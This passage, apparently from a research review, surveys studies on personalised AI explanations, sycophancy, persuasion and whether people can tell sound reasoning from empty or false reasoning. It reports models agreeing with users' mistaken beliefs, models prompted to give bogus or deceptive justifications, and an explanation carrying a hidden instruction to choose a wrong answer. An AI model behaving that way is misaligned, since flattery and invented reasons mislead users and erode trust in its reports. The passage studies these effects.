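Invented facts may also persist. In a small pilot with two fictional users, the researchers had models update a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 recorded that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept this entry after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The instructions encouraged entries to accumulate by telling models to keep old ones unless a new message contradicted them. If a later recommendation relied on an invented entry, an explanation could be faithful to the system's reason and still be wrong about the user.

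### Whether profiles make models more agreeable

A model that knows more about a user may also be more likely to agree with her. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy, and it can occur even when the model has no profile of the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests by Wang and others in which users simply stated a wrong belief, and models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average.

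Adding a profile has mixed effects. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models the same prompts with and without a random profile that covered age, education, personality and similar traits. Another LLM then compared the two responses. The table shows how often it picked the response written with the profile, so 50% means no difference:

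| Situation | More emotional validation | More acceptance of the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 26.8% |
| Moral judgement of the user's conduct | 63.8% | 50.9% |
| Debate | Not reported | 70.4% |

(For advice and moral judgement, "acceptance" means accepting how the user framed the problem. For debates, it means openness to the user's position.)

Models given a user's profile were usually warmer, but they more often challenged people who wanted advice. In debates they became more open to the user's side, though they did not necessarily give in. One model, Qwen3 235B, defended a position through ten rounds of objections. Having the opponent's profile did not make it abandon the position significantly more often, but it gave up the position more often when the opponent's arguments also drew on personal experience.

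Memory has had a stronger effect in some tests. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), profiles built from real users' conversations were associated with increases in agreement of 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. For some models, made-up conversations had a similar effect to real ones, so a longer prompt alone may make those models more agreeable. In the one model Kelley and Riedl checked, however, neutral text had no effect but basic demographic facts did.

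Agreement matters most here when the user is mistaken, and the studies seem to conflict on what happens then. Kelley and Riedl report that profiles did not systematically increase sycophancy on factual questions. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models with memory systems moved away from correct answers more than models that reread the earlier conversation. The type of information may explain the difference, because a memory can contain the user's misconception, while a profile that describes someone as a 40-year-old extravert gives the model no wrong answer to adopt. Sun and colleagues, who cite the memory study, say that summarising a conversation can keep the misconception and lose the context that would have clarified it.

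According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models often shift towards an answer in the prompt whether or not it is the user's own belief, so not all of this behaviour is flattery. The paper warns that training models to resist this shift could also make them less responsive to useful information.

### Trust in an AI that shares the user's opinions

People trust an AI more when it agrees with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK talk with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the topic and to behave like an extravert or an introvert.

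The more participants already favoured the AI's side, the more they trusted it, with correlations of 0.29 when it argued for the proposal and 0.24 when it argued against. Those who agreed more with its side also rated it as more competent, warmer and more persuasive. Matching the AI's personality to the participant's did not increase trust in the same way, as introverts trusted the introverted AI less than extraverts did, and the two groups trusted the extraverted AI equally.

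Participants were poor judges of the AI's influence on them. They found it more persuasive when it agreed with them, but they moved further towards its position when it disagreed. Eder and colleagues suggest that models may be unusually good at persuading people who disagree with them. Part of the result could also be a statistical artefact, because people who give a strong opinion once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nothing happens in between. That drift looks like persuasion when the AI argued the opposite side and like resistance when it argued the same side. A group that answered twice without a conversation would have shown how large the drift was.

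The topics had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether people trust an AI that shares their factual mistakes. The results on models and on people make it plausible that an assistant could store a user's wrong belief, repeat it and gain trust by doing so. But an experiment would have to follow the same users through all three steps to establish this.

A study of trust in unsupported claims presented as personal would need a comparison group using a non-personalised assistant. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed people who used personalised and non-personalised models over time. Several changes in how people interacted with the AI came mainly from repeated use, but personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. Without the comparison group, the researchers might have attributed all the changes to personalisation.

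### Whether tailored messages persuade more

Several experiments have tested whether messages written by LLMs are more persuasive when tailored to the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages using up to nine facts about each reader. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, on average, these were no more effective than a well-written generic message. By contrast, Eder and colleagues report that in several studies by Matz and others, personalised messages were more effective than non-personalised ones, especially when they matched a reader's openness or extraversion. Simchon and others also found that political advertisements were more effective when they matched the reader's personality, but the effects were small.

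Conversations might offer more room for tailoring than single messages. Salvi and others had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. Eder and colleagues report that GPT-4, when given information about its opponent, was 81.7% more likely than a human debater to increase agreement. That figure combines the effects of personalisation and of debating an AI. GPT-4 did better with the information than without it, whereas human debaters gained nothing from it.

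The quality of the generic message probably explains some of the disagreement, since a strong argument that suits most people is hard to improve by tailoring. The studies also used different kinds of information about readers to tailor their messages. Demographic facts may be little help in predicting which argument will persuade someone, while a personality trait at least suggests a tone. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* argues that whether personalisation can help is not a very interesting question, because a system that is allowed to personalise has strictly more options than one that is not. That is true in principle, but a system that misjudges its reader can make its message worse by personalising it.

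None of these studies measured how well a message explained anything. A persuasive message succeeds if it moves readers towards the intended view, whether or not that view is right, whereas a good explanation of a wrong answer should often make people less likely to accept it.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, distinguish rational persuasion, which appeals openly to reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. An explanation can persuade rationally, but they add that there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation, for example when a message selects only the facts that support its case. The daughter explanation of *Dark Water* is close to that line, and measuring how far people changed their minds would not distinguish it from an honest explanation.

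### The missing test of personalised errors

No published experiment appears to have tested whether personalised wording in explanations, compared with generic wording, changes how well people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

The closest study is *Adjust for Trust* (2025), in which people answered multiple-choice questions with help from an assistant based on Llama 3.1. When a user's trust was low, the assistant gave a reason for its answer. When trust was high, it gave a reason for a different answer, if it had one. Without these explanations, users with low trust rejected correct answers 65.1% of the time, and users with high trust accepted wrong answers 56.4% of the time. With them, the rates fell to 44.4% and 42.4%.

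Both kinds of mistake became less common, which could mean that users got better at telling when the assistant was right. It could also mean that low-trust users accepted more of everything and high-trust users accepted less, since the two rates come from these separate groups and the explanations pushed each group away from its usual mistake. The assistant also adapted which side it argued for rather than how it addressed the reader, and the comparison group saw no explanations.

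The driving experiment with hidden roadblocks also included wrong advice, but it personalised the format of the explanations and not their wording.

The older research on personality sketches suggests a simple first experiment. Researchers could show participants identical explanations of right and wrong answers, and tell half of them that the AI had written the text for them and half that everyone received the same text. Any difference in how often the two groups accepted the wrong answers would come only from what they were told. Snyder and Larson ran the equivalent comparison in 1972, but without any wrong answers.

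## Explanations with no content or the wrong content

Some experiments keep the look of an explanation but remove its content or replace it with something false. In most of them, people who saw one explanation at a time rated empty or false explanations almost as highly as sound ones. The effects on what people did next varied more.

### Chess moves and retirement ages

Studies of placebic explanations, which have no real content, have had mixed results. The most direct tests are two papers from late 2025 by Shymanski and colleagues. They cite a small study by Eiband and others in which placebic explanations raised trust about as much as real ones did, and one by Nourani and others in which meaningful and meaningless heatmaps had clearly different effects on users' confidence. Both 2025 papers compared placebic explanations with no explanation and with "actionable" ones, which contain something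 the reader can use next time.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught online workers two chess tactics, including the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Participants did up to ten practice puzzles and then up to five test puzzles without help. When someone chose a wrong move in practice, the AI recommended the right one. One group got only the recommendation. The placebic group also read a line such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew. For the same puzzle, the actionable group read that the pawn would fork the king and rook.

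In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen asked 189 people, 63 in each group, when fictional Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Starting later means larger monthly payments but fewer of them, so the best age depends partly on how long the person will live. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best age and how far off they had been. People given the placebic text might also read that claiming at 70 produced the most benefits in the long run. Those given the actionable text read that this person would live a long time and should therefore wait for larger payments. Everyone then completed ten test cases without explanations, with a bonus for accuracy.

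| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score, practice (higher is better) | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Chess score, test | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Pension error in years, practice (lower is better) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Pension error in years, test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both tests, the actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group. Its advantage over people who saw no explanation was significant for the bonuses people earned in the pension test, but not for their errors in years (p = 0.073) or for the chess scores.

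Satisfaction ratings did not distinguish the useful explanations from the empty ones in either study. In the chess study, the three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice session or with the AI. In the pension study, the placebic and actionable groups were equally satisfied with the AI to within half a point on a seven-point scale, though the result only just passed the test for equivalence (p = 0.048). The team had predicted that people would be more satisfied with placebic explanations than with none, but neither study found this, so the papers do not show that empty explanations please people.

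The two papers do not share data. The chess players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and the pension group from Prolific, another recruitment website, and the pension paper describes the chess experiment as earlier work. But the same three researchers designed both experiments, with the same three conditions and similar questionnaires, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

The chess result is the weaker one. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished, had taken over five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. That left 70 people. The share they discarded was about the same in each group, which is some reassurance. The score also rewards speed, since it is

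score = 1 / √(moves × seconds).

Someone who solves a puzzle in the minimum two moves scores 0.129 if they take 30 seconds and 0.102 if they take 48 seconds, so the gap between the actionable and placebic groups could be mostly due to differences in speed.

### How satisfaction can stay level while performance changes

The questions about the AI covered whether people had enjoyed it, enjoyed working with it and been satisfied with its explanations. People can rate a clear, relevant-looking sentence highly on all of these without learning anything from it. Each participant also saw only one kind of explanation, so someone who read only that filing at 70 was best could not know that others were told why.

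The test showed participants their errors, so they knew how well they were doing. In the pension study, people with smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session (a correlation of −0.39 between error and satisfaction) and thought the explanations had helped them more (−0.32). Satisfaction with the AI was almost unrelated to error (−0.07).

Satisfaction ratings can fail to show that an explanation helped, even when people who perform better are more satisfied. The kind of explanation accounted for about 6% of the variation in test errors, and test errors accounted for about 15% of the variation in satisfaction with the practice session. If explanations affected satisfaction only by reducing errors, they would account for 6% of 15%, or about 1%, of its variation. A study of 189 people would usually fail to detect an effect that small.

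### One at a time or side by side

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, let people compare explanations directly. They asked 99 people to imagine being reporters choosing headlines with help from GPT-3.5. The model wrote its suggestions in several styles. In some it gave its reasons, in others it gave deliberately false reasons, as the researchers had instructed, and in one it gave no reasons, only an opening claim that it had thought deeply and considered a wide range of possibilities.

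Participants first rated the responses one at a time. Most agreed with "I trust this assistant" whatever the style, and the styles did not differ significantly in trust (p = 0.60), competence or usefulness. But when participants then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness, they placed the model's ordinary explanations above the false ones, and the false ones above the empty claim of deep thought.

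This is partly because a five-point scale hides small preferences. A reader who finds two responses good enough can give each a four, but in a ranking she has to put one first. Suppose 80 of the 99 people slightly prefer the ordinary explanation to the false one, but only ten of them prefer it enough to give it an extra point. The average ratings then differ by about 0.1 points, which the usual variation in ratings would easily hide. The ranking, however, shows a majority of 80 to 19.

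A comparison can also show readers that an explanation leaves out the main reason, even if it looks complete on its own. If Anna sees only the daughter explanation of *Dark Water*, nothing prompts her to ask whether the system used the genre.

But even readers who compare explanations side by side can't tell from the comparison which one is faithful. The "genuine" explanations in this experiment were the model's own accounts, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that these may not reflect its real reasoning. Some of the false explanations referred to randomly chosen earlier articles, and participants complained about irrelevant information, so they may have been marking explanations down for irrelevance. The suggested headlines also differed between styles, which could have affected the rankings.

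People usually see one response at a time outside the laboratory. For everyday use, the flat ratings are therefore probably the better guide.

### Heatmaps that missed the face

Similar results go back to at least 2020. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, had 1,058 people guess ages from photographs, most of them with the help of an AI's guess. Some also saw a heatmap of the areas that had supposedly influenced the AI. The guesses always came from the same model, but the heatmaps had three sources:

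- "Strong" heatmaps came from that model and mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face.
- "Spurious" heatmaps came from a model trained on altered photographs in which the brightness of the background depended on age. They often highlighted the background.
- "Random" heatmaps highlighted arbitrary patches near the edge of the picture.

| What people saw | Rating of the explanation (out of 7) | Average error in years |
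|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | – | 10.0 |
| AI's guess | – | 8.4 |
| Guess and strong heatmap | 5.37 | 8.0 |
| Guess and spurious heatmap | 5.05 | 8.5 |
| Guess and random heatmap | 4.71 | 8.7 |

People rated the better heatmaps higher, so they noticed some difference in quality, but even random patches scored above the middle of the scale. This is partly because the question asked both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, and a red patch on a wall is easy to understand. Heatmap quality had no significant effect on people's errors or on how closely they followed the AI, though the researchers designed the study to detect differences of about a year, so it could have missed smaller ones. Giving the AI a name, Pat, and a cartoon face led to the same average error as the strong heatmaps.

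Some participants noticed the problem. One called the highlighting "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another wrote that the AI had done a poor job of recognising the face, but that they had gone along with it because the ages sounded mostly right. That was sensible, since the guesses came from a decent model. Keeping the guesses the same let Chu and colleagues isolate the effect of the explanation, but it also made ignoring a bad one harmless. In ordinary use, a heatmap that highlights the wall would be a sign that the guess might be wrong.

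### A thesis on hate-speech labels

*Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026), a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, did include wrong answers. Eight people looked at 100 posts that BERT, an older language model, had classified for hate speech. They saw each post with the label alone and with three kinds of explanation written by a GPT model. One kind was based partly on SHAP scores, which estimate how much each word contributed to the label.

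All three kinds of explanation scored higher than the label alone for plausibility, faithfulness and trust. Trust in wrong classifications was 96–98% of trust in correct ones. Participants could read the posts themselves, so they had a fair chance of spotting the mistakes. But people often disagree about what counts as hate speech, and some participants may have thought that a "wrong" label was right.

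Participants also could not reliably tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Their faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation (below 0.03) with the thesis's measure of faithfulness. Adding the SHAP scores raised the ratings slightly, by about 0.17 points, but did not make participants any better at telling the two kinds of explanation apart.

The thesis measured faithfulness against words that human annotators had marked as the reasons for a label. An explanation could match those words perfectly and still misreport why BERT chose the label. The near-zero correlation therefore means that readers' ratings were almost unrelated to how well an explanation matched the annotators' reasons, but it does not show whether readers could recognise the model's actual basis for a label. The 9,600 ratings came from only eight people, so the results may not hold for other readers.

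### Noticing a bad explanation and following it anyway

Readers who recognise a poor explanation may still accept the answer that comes with it. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, asked 300 Americans to rate ten statements about health from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). Participants could change each rating after seeing an AI's verdict on the statement, and half of the verdicts were wrong.

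One group saw only the verdicts. Another also saw implausible explanations, which were vague, supported the opposite conclusion or strayed off the subject, for instance by discussing cats when the statement was about humans. A third group saw plausible explanations written by ChatGPT. The table averages the shares of people who moved towards the AI's verdict:

| Explanation | Five wrong verdicts | Five right verdicts |
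|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 60% |
| Implausible | 59% | 61% |
| Plausible | 72% | 66% |

Implausible explanations had about the same effect as no explanation. Plausible ones were more persuasive, and they added more support for the wrong verdicts (17 percentage points) than for the right ones (6 points). Some of that difference may come from the statements, since people who were already sure of a true statement could not become much surer. Before people saw the wrong verdicts, their average opinion was on the right side for three of the five statements. Verdicts with plausible explanations moved it to the wrong side on all three, those with implausible explanations on one, and those without explanations on none. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) suggests the same danger with news headlines.

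Afterwards, 42% of the people who had seen implausible explanations criticised the quality of the advice. Sergeeva and colleagues do not report how far those people had changed their ratings. But 79% of the group moved towards the verdict on one statement, so at least 21% of the group must have both moved and complained. They may have dismissed the explanation but kept some faith in the verdict, like the participant who trusted the AI's guesses about age. Even a small move also counted towards the 79%, and people lost nothing by being wrong.

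### Bogus reasons for Eurovision predictions

Some evidence suggests that false explanations put people off. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) tested "bogus explanations", which sound plausible but have no connection to how the AI works. Eighty people judged whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last in the contest. They then saw the predictions of a simulated AI that was right half the time. For half of the participants, each prediction came with an explanation by ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to treat a randomly chosen line of the lyrics as the main reason.

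Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations changed at least one answer to match the AI, compared with ten of the 40 who saw no explanations. That difference is not significant, and on average people in both groups switched in 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Before they saw any predictions, the group with explanations had taken longer and done better (70% correct versus 63%), so they may have had better reason to keep their answers. Their median trust was slightly higher, at −0.22 compared with −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, but only 31 people answered the trust questions. The study is too small to show whether bogus explanations make people more or less likely to follow an AI.

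Some of the explanations praised the singer's delivery, although participants had read that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics. No participant mentioned this discrepancy in the comments. One did notice that explanations of different songs contradicted each other, which can't be seen by reading a single explanation.

A later experiment by the same team suggests that people miss such clues partly because they often spend little time on the AI's advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, then see an AI's prediction and decide again. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw it did not follow it. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice.

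The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest question, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Some people may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. But participants generally spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with them as when it disagreed, so people are likely to miss bad reasons for an answer they already believe.

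When the AI disagreed with participants, written explanations could be very persuasive. Participants who had never used AI switched to its answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong (d′ ≈ 0.11). Those who had used AI before and saw the same kind of explanation switched 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong (d′ ≈ 0.36). The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs confirming.

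### Warnings about errors

One possible remedy is to warn readers that explanations may contain mistakes. Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2024) tried this in a survey of 164 people, reported in *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph*. The explanations linked a recommended film to one the viewer had enjoyed, for example through a shared actor, like the path from *Interstellar* to *Dark Water*. Some contained false or incoherent links that a model had generated. The researchers warned one group about possible errors and asked everyone to report any they found.

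| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate explanations reported | 33.3% | 13.3% |
| Accurate explanations wrongly reported | 10.7% | 22.0% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.81 | −0.34 |

The warned group missed more real errors and raised more false alarms. Its d′ is below zero because it reported errors in accurate explanations more often than in inaccurate ones. Greater suspicion alone can't explain this, since suspicious readers should also have caught more real errors. The warning also lowered trust by 0.36 points on a three-point scale for accurate explanations, but by only 0.12 for inaccurate ones.

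One survey is not enough to conclude that warnings backfire. Balloccu and colleagues report no significance test for these percentages. They wrote the accurate explanations by hand but took the inaccurate ones from a model, so the two sets may have differed in style. They write that warned participants gave lower ratings overall, but their table shows higher ratings for several qualities. Participants judged films for randomly assigned viewers, so they could not use their own viewing history to spot mistakes.

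A general warning might not help because people still wouldn't know where to look for errors. A careful reader can find errors planted in the working of an exam problem by checking the steps, but only someone who knows a film's cast would notice a false claim about it.

### Scores that rate the explanation

More specific help has worked better. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, developed quality scores for AI systems that answer questions about pictures. Blind people use such systems, and they can't compare the explanation with the picture. One score, visual fidelity, is the share of the visual details in the explanation that another AI model confirms when it checks the picture. The other, contrastiveness, measures how well the explanation rules out the other possible answers:

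contrastiveness = (support for the chosen answer) / (total support for all possible answers).

In one example, a system was asked what time of day a photograph showed and wrongly answered "noon", citing a clock and the position of the shadows. The checking model confirmed half of the details, so visual fidelity was 0.50. With the answers blanked out, the explanation scored 0.98 for supporting "noon", 0.72 for "afternoon" (the right answer) and 0.01 for "morning", so contrastiveness was 0.98/1.71, or 0.57. The explanation was fluent, but the product of the two scores was low, at about 0.29.

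The researchers then showed people questions, answers and explanations without the pictures, and asked whether each answer was right. Thirty people took part in each version of the experiment and made 300 judgements in total. On one set of questions, displaying the combined score raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with the explanation alone. They accepted wrong answers less often, by 15.4 points, and also rejected right answers less often, by 5.3 points. Because both kinds of mistake fell, the scores did more than make people cautious. (These figures leave out answers that people marked "unsure".)

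He and colleagues also ran two controls. In the first, the real scores helped more than random numbers in the same format, so the benefit did not come just from seeing a number. In the second, the same scores helped about as much when they were given a different name, such as "AI confidence". Participants seem to have followed the number without needing to know what it measured. The scores made their decisions more accurate, but probably did not make them better at judging an explanation.

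Readers who follow a score will also follow it when it is wrong. The combined score was no higher for GPT-4o's correct answers about photographs taken by blind people than for its incorrect ones. The researchers attribute this mainly to an overly strict answer key.

Describing which details the checking model could and could not confirm worked as well as showing the visual-fidelity score, or slightly better. The description comes closer to helping people notice errors, because it points to the doubtful part of the explanation. A similar description of contrastiveness, which listed the other answers the explanation supported, made people less accurate than the numerical score did.

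All of this depends on a checker with access to something the reader lacks, which here is the picture. For Anna, it would be the database behind her recommendations. Balloccu and colleagues propose using the database earlier, while the model is writing, to prevent it from including any link that isn't in the database. Anna would then no longer have to catch false links between films, although a true link could still be a poor reason to watch *Dark Water*.

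## Model reasoning shown beside exam problems

Exam problems have definite answers, and a reader with enough knowledge can check the reasoning step by step. That should make bad explanations easier to catch than in film recommendations, where the evidence is in a database the viewer can't see. In four experiments from 2026, people saw exam-style problems with an AI's answers and different versions of its reasoning. People generally liked having the reasoning, but it helped their accuracy much less, and in one experiment people who saw full reasoning traces did worse.

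### Right and wrong answers to hard science problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates because they wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not easily check the answer. They gave each participant eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

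The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **Answer only:** no explanation.
- **Trace:** DeepSeek R1's full reasoning trace.
- **Summary:** a summary of the trace in under 250 words, written by GPT-4o-mini.
- **One-sided explanation:** an argument that the answer was correct, written by another model, DeepSeek V3.
- **Dual explanation:** reasons why the answer might be correct, followed by reasons why it might be wrong, also by DeepSeek V3.

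DeepSeek V3 received only the problem and the answer, not the reasoning behind the answer. Its instructions for the one-sided explanation were to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.

Palod and colleagues compare the dual explanation to peer review, in which reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else decides whether to accept it. Other researchers had already tried two-sided explanations in fact-checking.

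### What false trust measures

The study's main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = (wrong answers accepted) / (all answers accepted)

If Anna accepts five of the eight answers and two of those five are wrong, her false trust is 2/5, or 40%. False trust differs from the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of wrong answers that people accept. Anna accepts two of the four wrong answers, so her F is 50%.

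False trust has the advantage of answering a practical question: if someone believes an answer, how likely is it to be wrong? But it depends on the AI's accuracy as well as the reader's judgment. If p is the AI's accuracy and H is the hit rate,

false trust = (1 − p) × F / (p × H + (1 − p) × F).

People who saw the model's reasoning accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. Because half the answers were wrong, their false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 41.9%. If they accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from an AI that was right 90% of the time, their false trust would be 7.4%, although they would be no better at spotting errors.

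Cautious people also tend to do better on this measure. Someone who accepts only the answer she is surest of scores zero for false trust if that answer is right, even if she rejects the other three right answers. Because of this problem, Palod and colleagues also report how often people accepted right and wrong answers.

### Whether only dual explanations helped

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only dual explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own figures do not support this:

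| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

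The columns for d′ (discrimination) and c (response bias) do not appear in the paper. They are recalculated from the pooled acceptance rates using the signal detection formulas. Each rate is based on about 100 judgments.

People who saw either the dual explanation or a summary accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone, although the paper describes the dual explanation as the only condition with this effect. Those who saw traces accepted 14.6 percentage points more right answers and almost the same share of wrong ones, so they were not accepting answers indiscriminately. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of both, and it did so much more for right answers (13.6 points) than for wrong ones (3.8 points).

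False trust was lower with all four kinds of explanation than with the answer alone, although the paper also says that traces and one-sided explanations increased it. In a footnote, Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure for the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But they assigned people to the conditions at random, so the other groups should have had equally limited knowledge. If an explanation helped those groups make up for it, that is a benefit of the explanation.

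People who saw traces and people who saw dual explanations were almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong, as measured by d′, but those who saw traces accepted answers more readily. If they had been as cautious as the dual-explanation group, with their d′ unchanged, their false trust would have fallen from 41.9% to about 40.3%, slightly below the 40.9% for dual explanations.

The value of that extra caution depends on how often the AI is wrong. Going by the experiment, switching from traces to dual explanations would mean people accept about seven fewer of every 100 wrong answers and seven fewer of every 100 right ones. If an AI is right 90% of the time, 1,000 answers would include 900 right and 100 wrong. If people kept the same habits, dual explanations would prevent them from accepting about seven wrong answers but would also lead them to reject about 66 more right ones.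 That could still be worthwhile if a wrong answer might injure someone, but not if it would only lose them a few marks on a practice exam.

### How much the numbers can support

These results do not prove that traces help. The standard error of each d′ is about 0.18, so the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about 0.26. The largest difference, between traces and the answer alone, is 0.42, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The four explanation groups combined also show no significant improvement over the answer alone.

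The true uncertainty is probably greater, because these estimates treat each judgment as independent, but each person made eight judgments and four of the eight problems were the same for everyone. An unusually clear or misleading explanation for one of those four could have shifted a whole group's results. Pooling people who have different thresholds for saying yes also tends to make d′ lower than it is for a typical person.

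The data also have minor inconsistencies. The percentages for the answer alone and the dual explanation fit 96 judgments of each kind instead of 100, which suggests that one person's data are missing from each group. Another table in the paper gives acceptance rates for right answers that differ by up to 1.4 points. Neither problem changes the overall findings.

Palod and colleagues also compared people's results by how well they knew the problem. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might be able to find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table shows how often their judgments of the AI's answer were correct:

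| What people saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Dual explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

The last column most closely matches the situation the study set out to examine. For the problems in that column, people did best with traces, and false trust was also lowest (43.9%, against 45.9% for dual explanations). People did best with dual explanations when they thought they might be able to solve the problem.

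People who already knew the solution seem to have done worse with dual explanations than with no explanation, perhaps because the objections made them doubt themselves. But the 61.5% probably represents only 8 correct judgments out of 13, so the difference may be due to chance.

The one problem the paper reproduces in full illustrates how an objection could mislead someone. DeepSeek R1 solved the integral correctly. The reasons against its answer mostly listed mistakes that somebody could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in a later step, without identifying an actual mistake. A reader who doesn't know enough calculus to check that step and dismiss the objection may count it as evidence against a correct answer. If objections to wrong answers tend to be more specific, readers could learn to use that difference, but the experiment did not test this.

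### Helpful explanations and correct judgments

After judging each answer, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the dual explanations, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. Traces are not always faithful, but the model did write them on the way to its answer. The one-sided explanations, which participants most often found helpful, came from a different model that had seen none of that text. This is strong evidence that feeling one has understood a model's reasoning is a poor guide to where the explanation came from.

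The ratings also had a different relationship to accuracy in different conditions. The paper's percentages are detailed enough to recover the number of answers that people accepted:

| Explanation and rating | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 | 0.20 |
| Trace, not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 | 0.82 |
| Dual explanation, helpful | 53 of 73 | 30 of 66 | 0.72 |
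| Dual explanation, not helpful | 12 of 23 | 15 of 30 | 0.05 |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they found the trace unhelpful. With dual explanations, this pattern was reversed.

The helpfulness ratings may be the study's best argument for dual explanations, but they might partly reflect whether the text had supported the reader's verdict. People rated the reasoning after they had judged the answer. A trace leads to the model's answer, so someone who has just rejected that answer is unlikely to call the trace helpful. Participants found the trace helpful in only 15 of the 71 cases where they rejected the answer. A dual explanation also gives reasons to reject the answer, and participants found it helpful in 56 of the 82 cases where they rejected the answer.

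The difference between the two patterns is larger than chance would usually produce, but it is one of many possible comparisons in a small dataset. In a better test, people would rate the reasoning before judging the answer.

### Logic problems solved with an AI's help

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, with 559 people in the United States. Participants solved ten problems like those in the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, while talking to a chatbot, rather than just accepting or rejecting an AI's answers. In one problem, they had to choose which of five statements was most similar to Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common.

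One group received only the chatbot's answers. Another received each answer with a summary of the model's reasoning. A third saw a full reasoning trace first and could then press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right half the time, so anyone who copied all its answers would score 5 out of 10.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
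| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Enjoyment (from −3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

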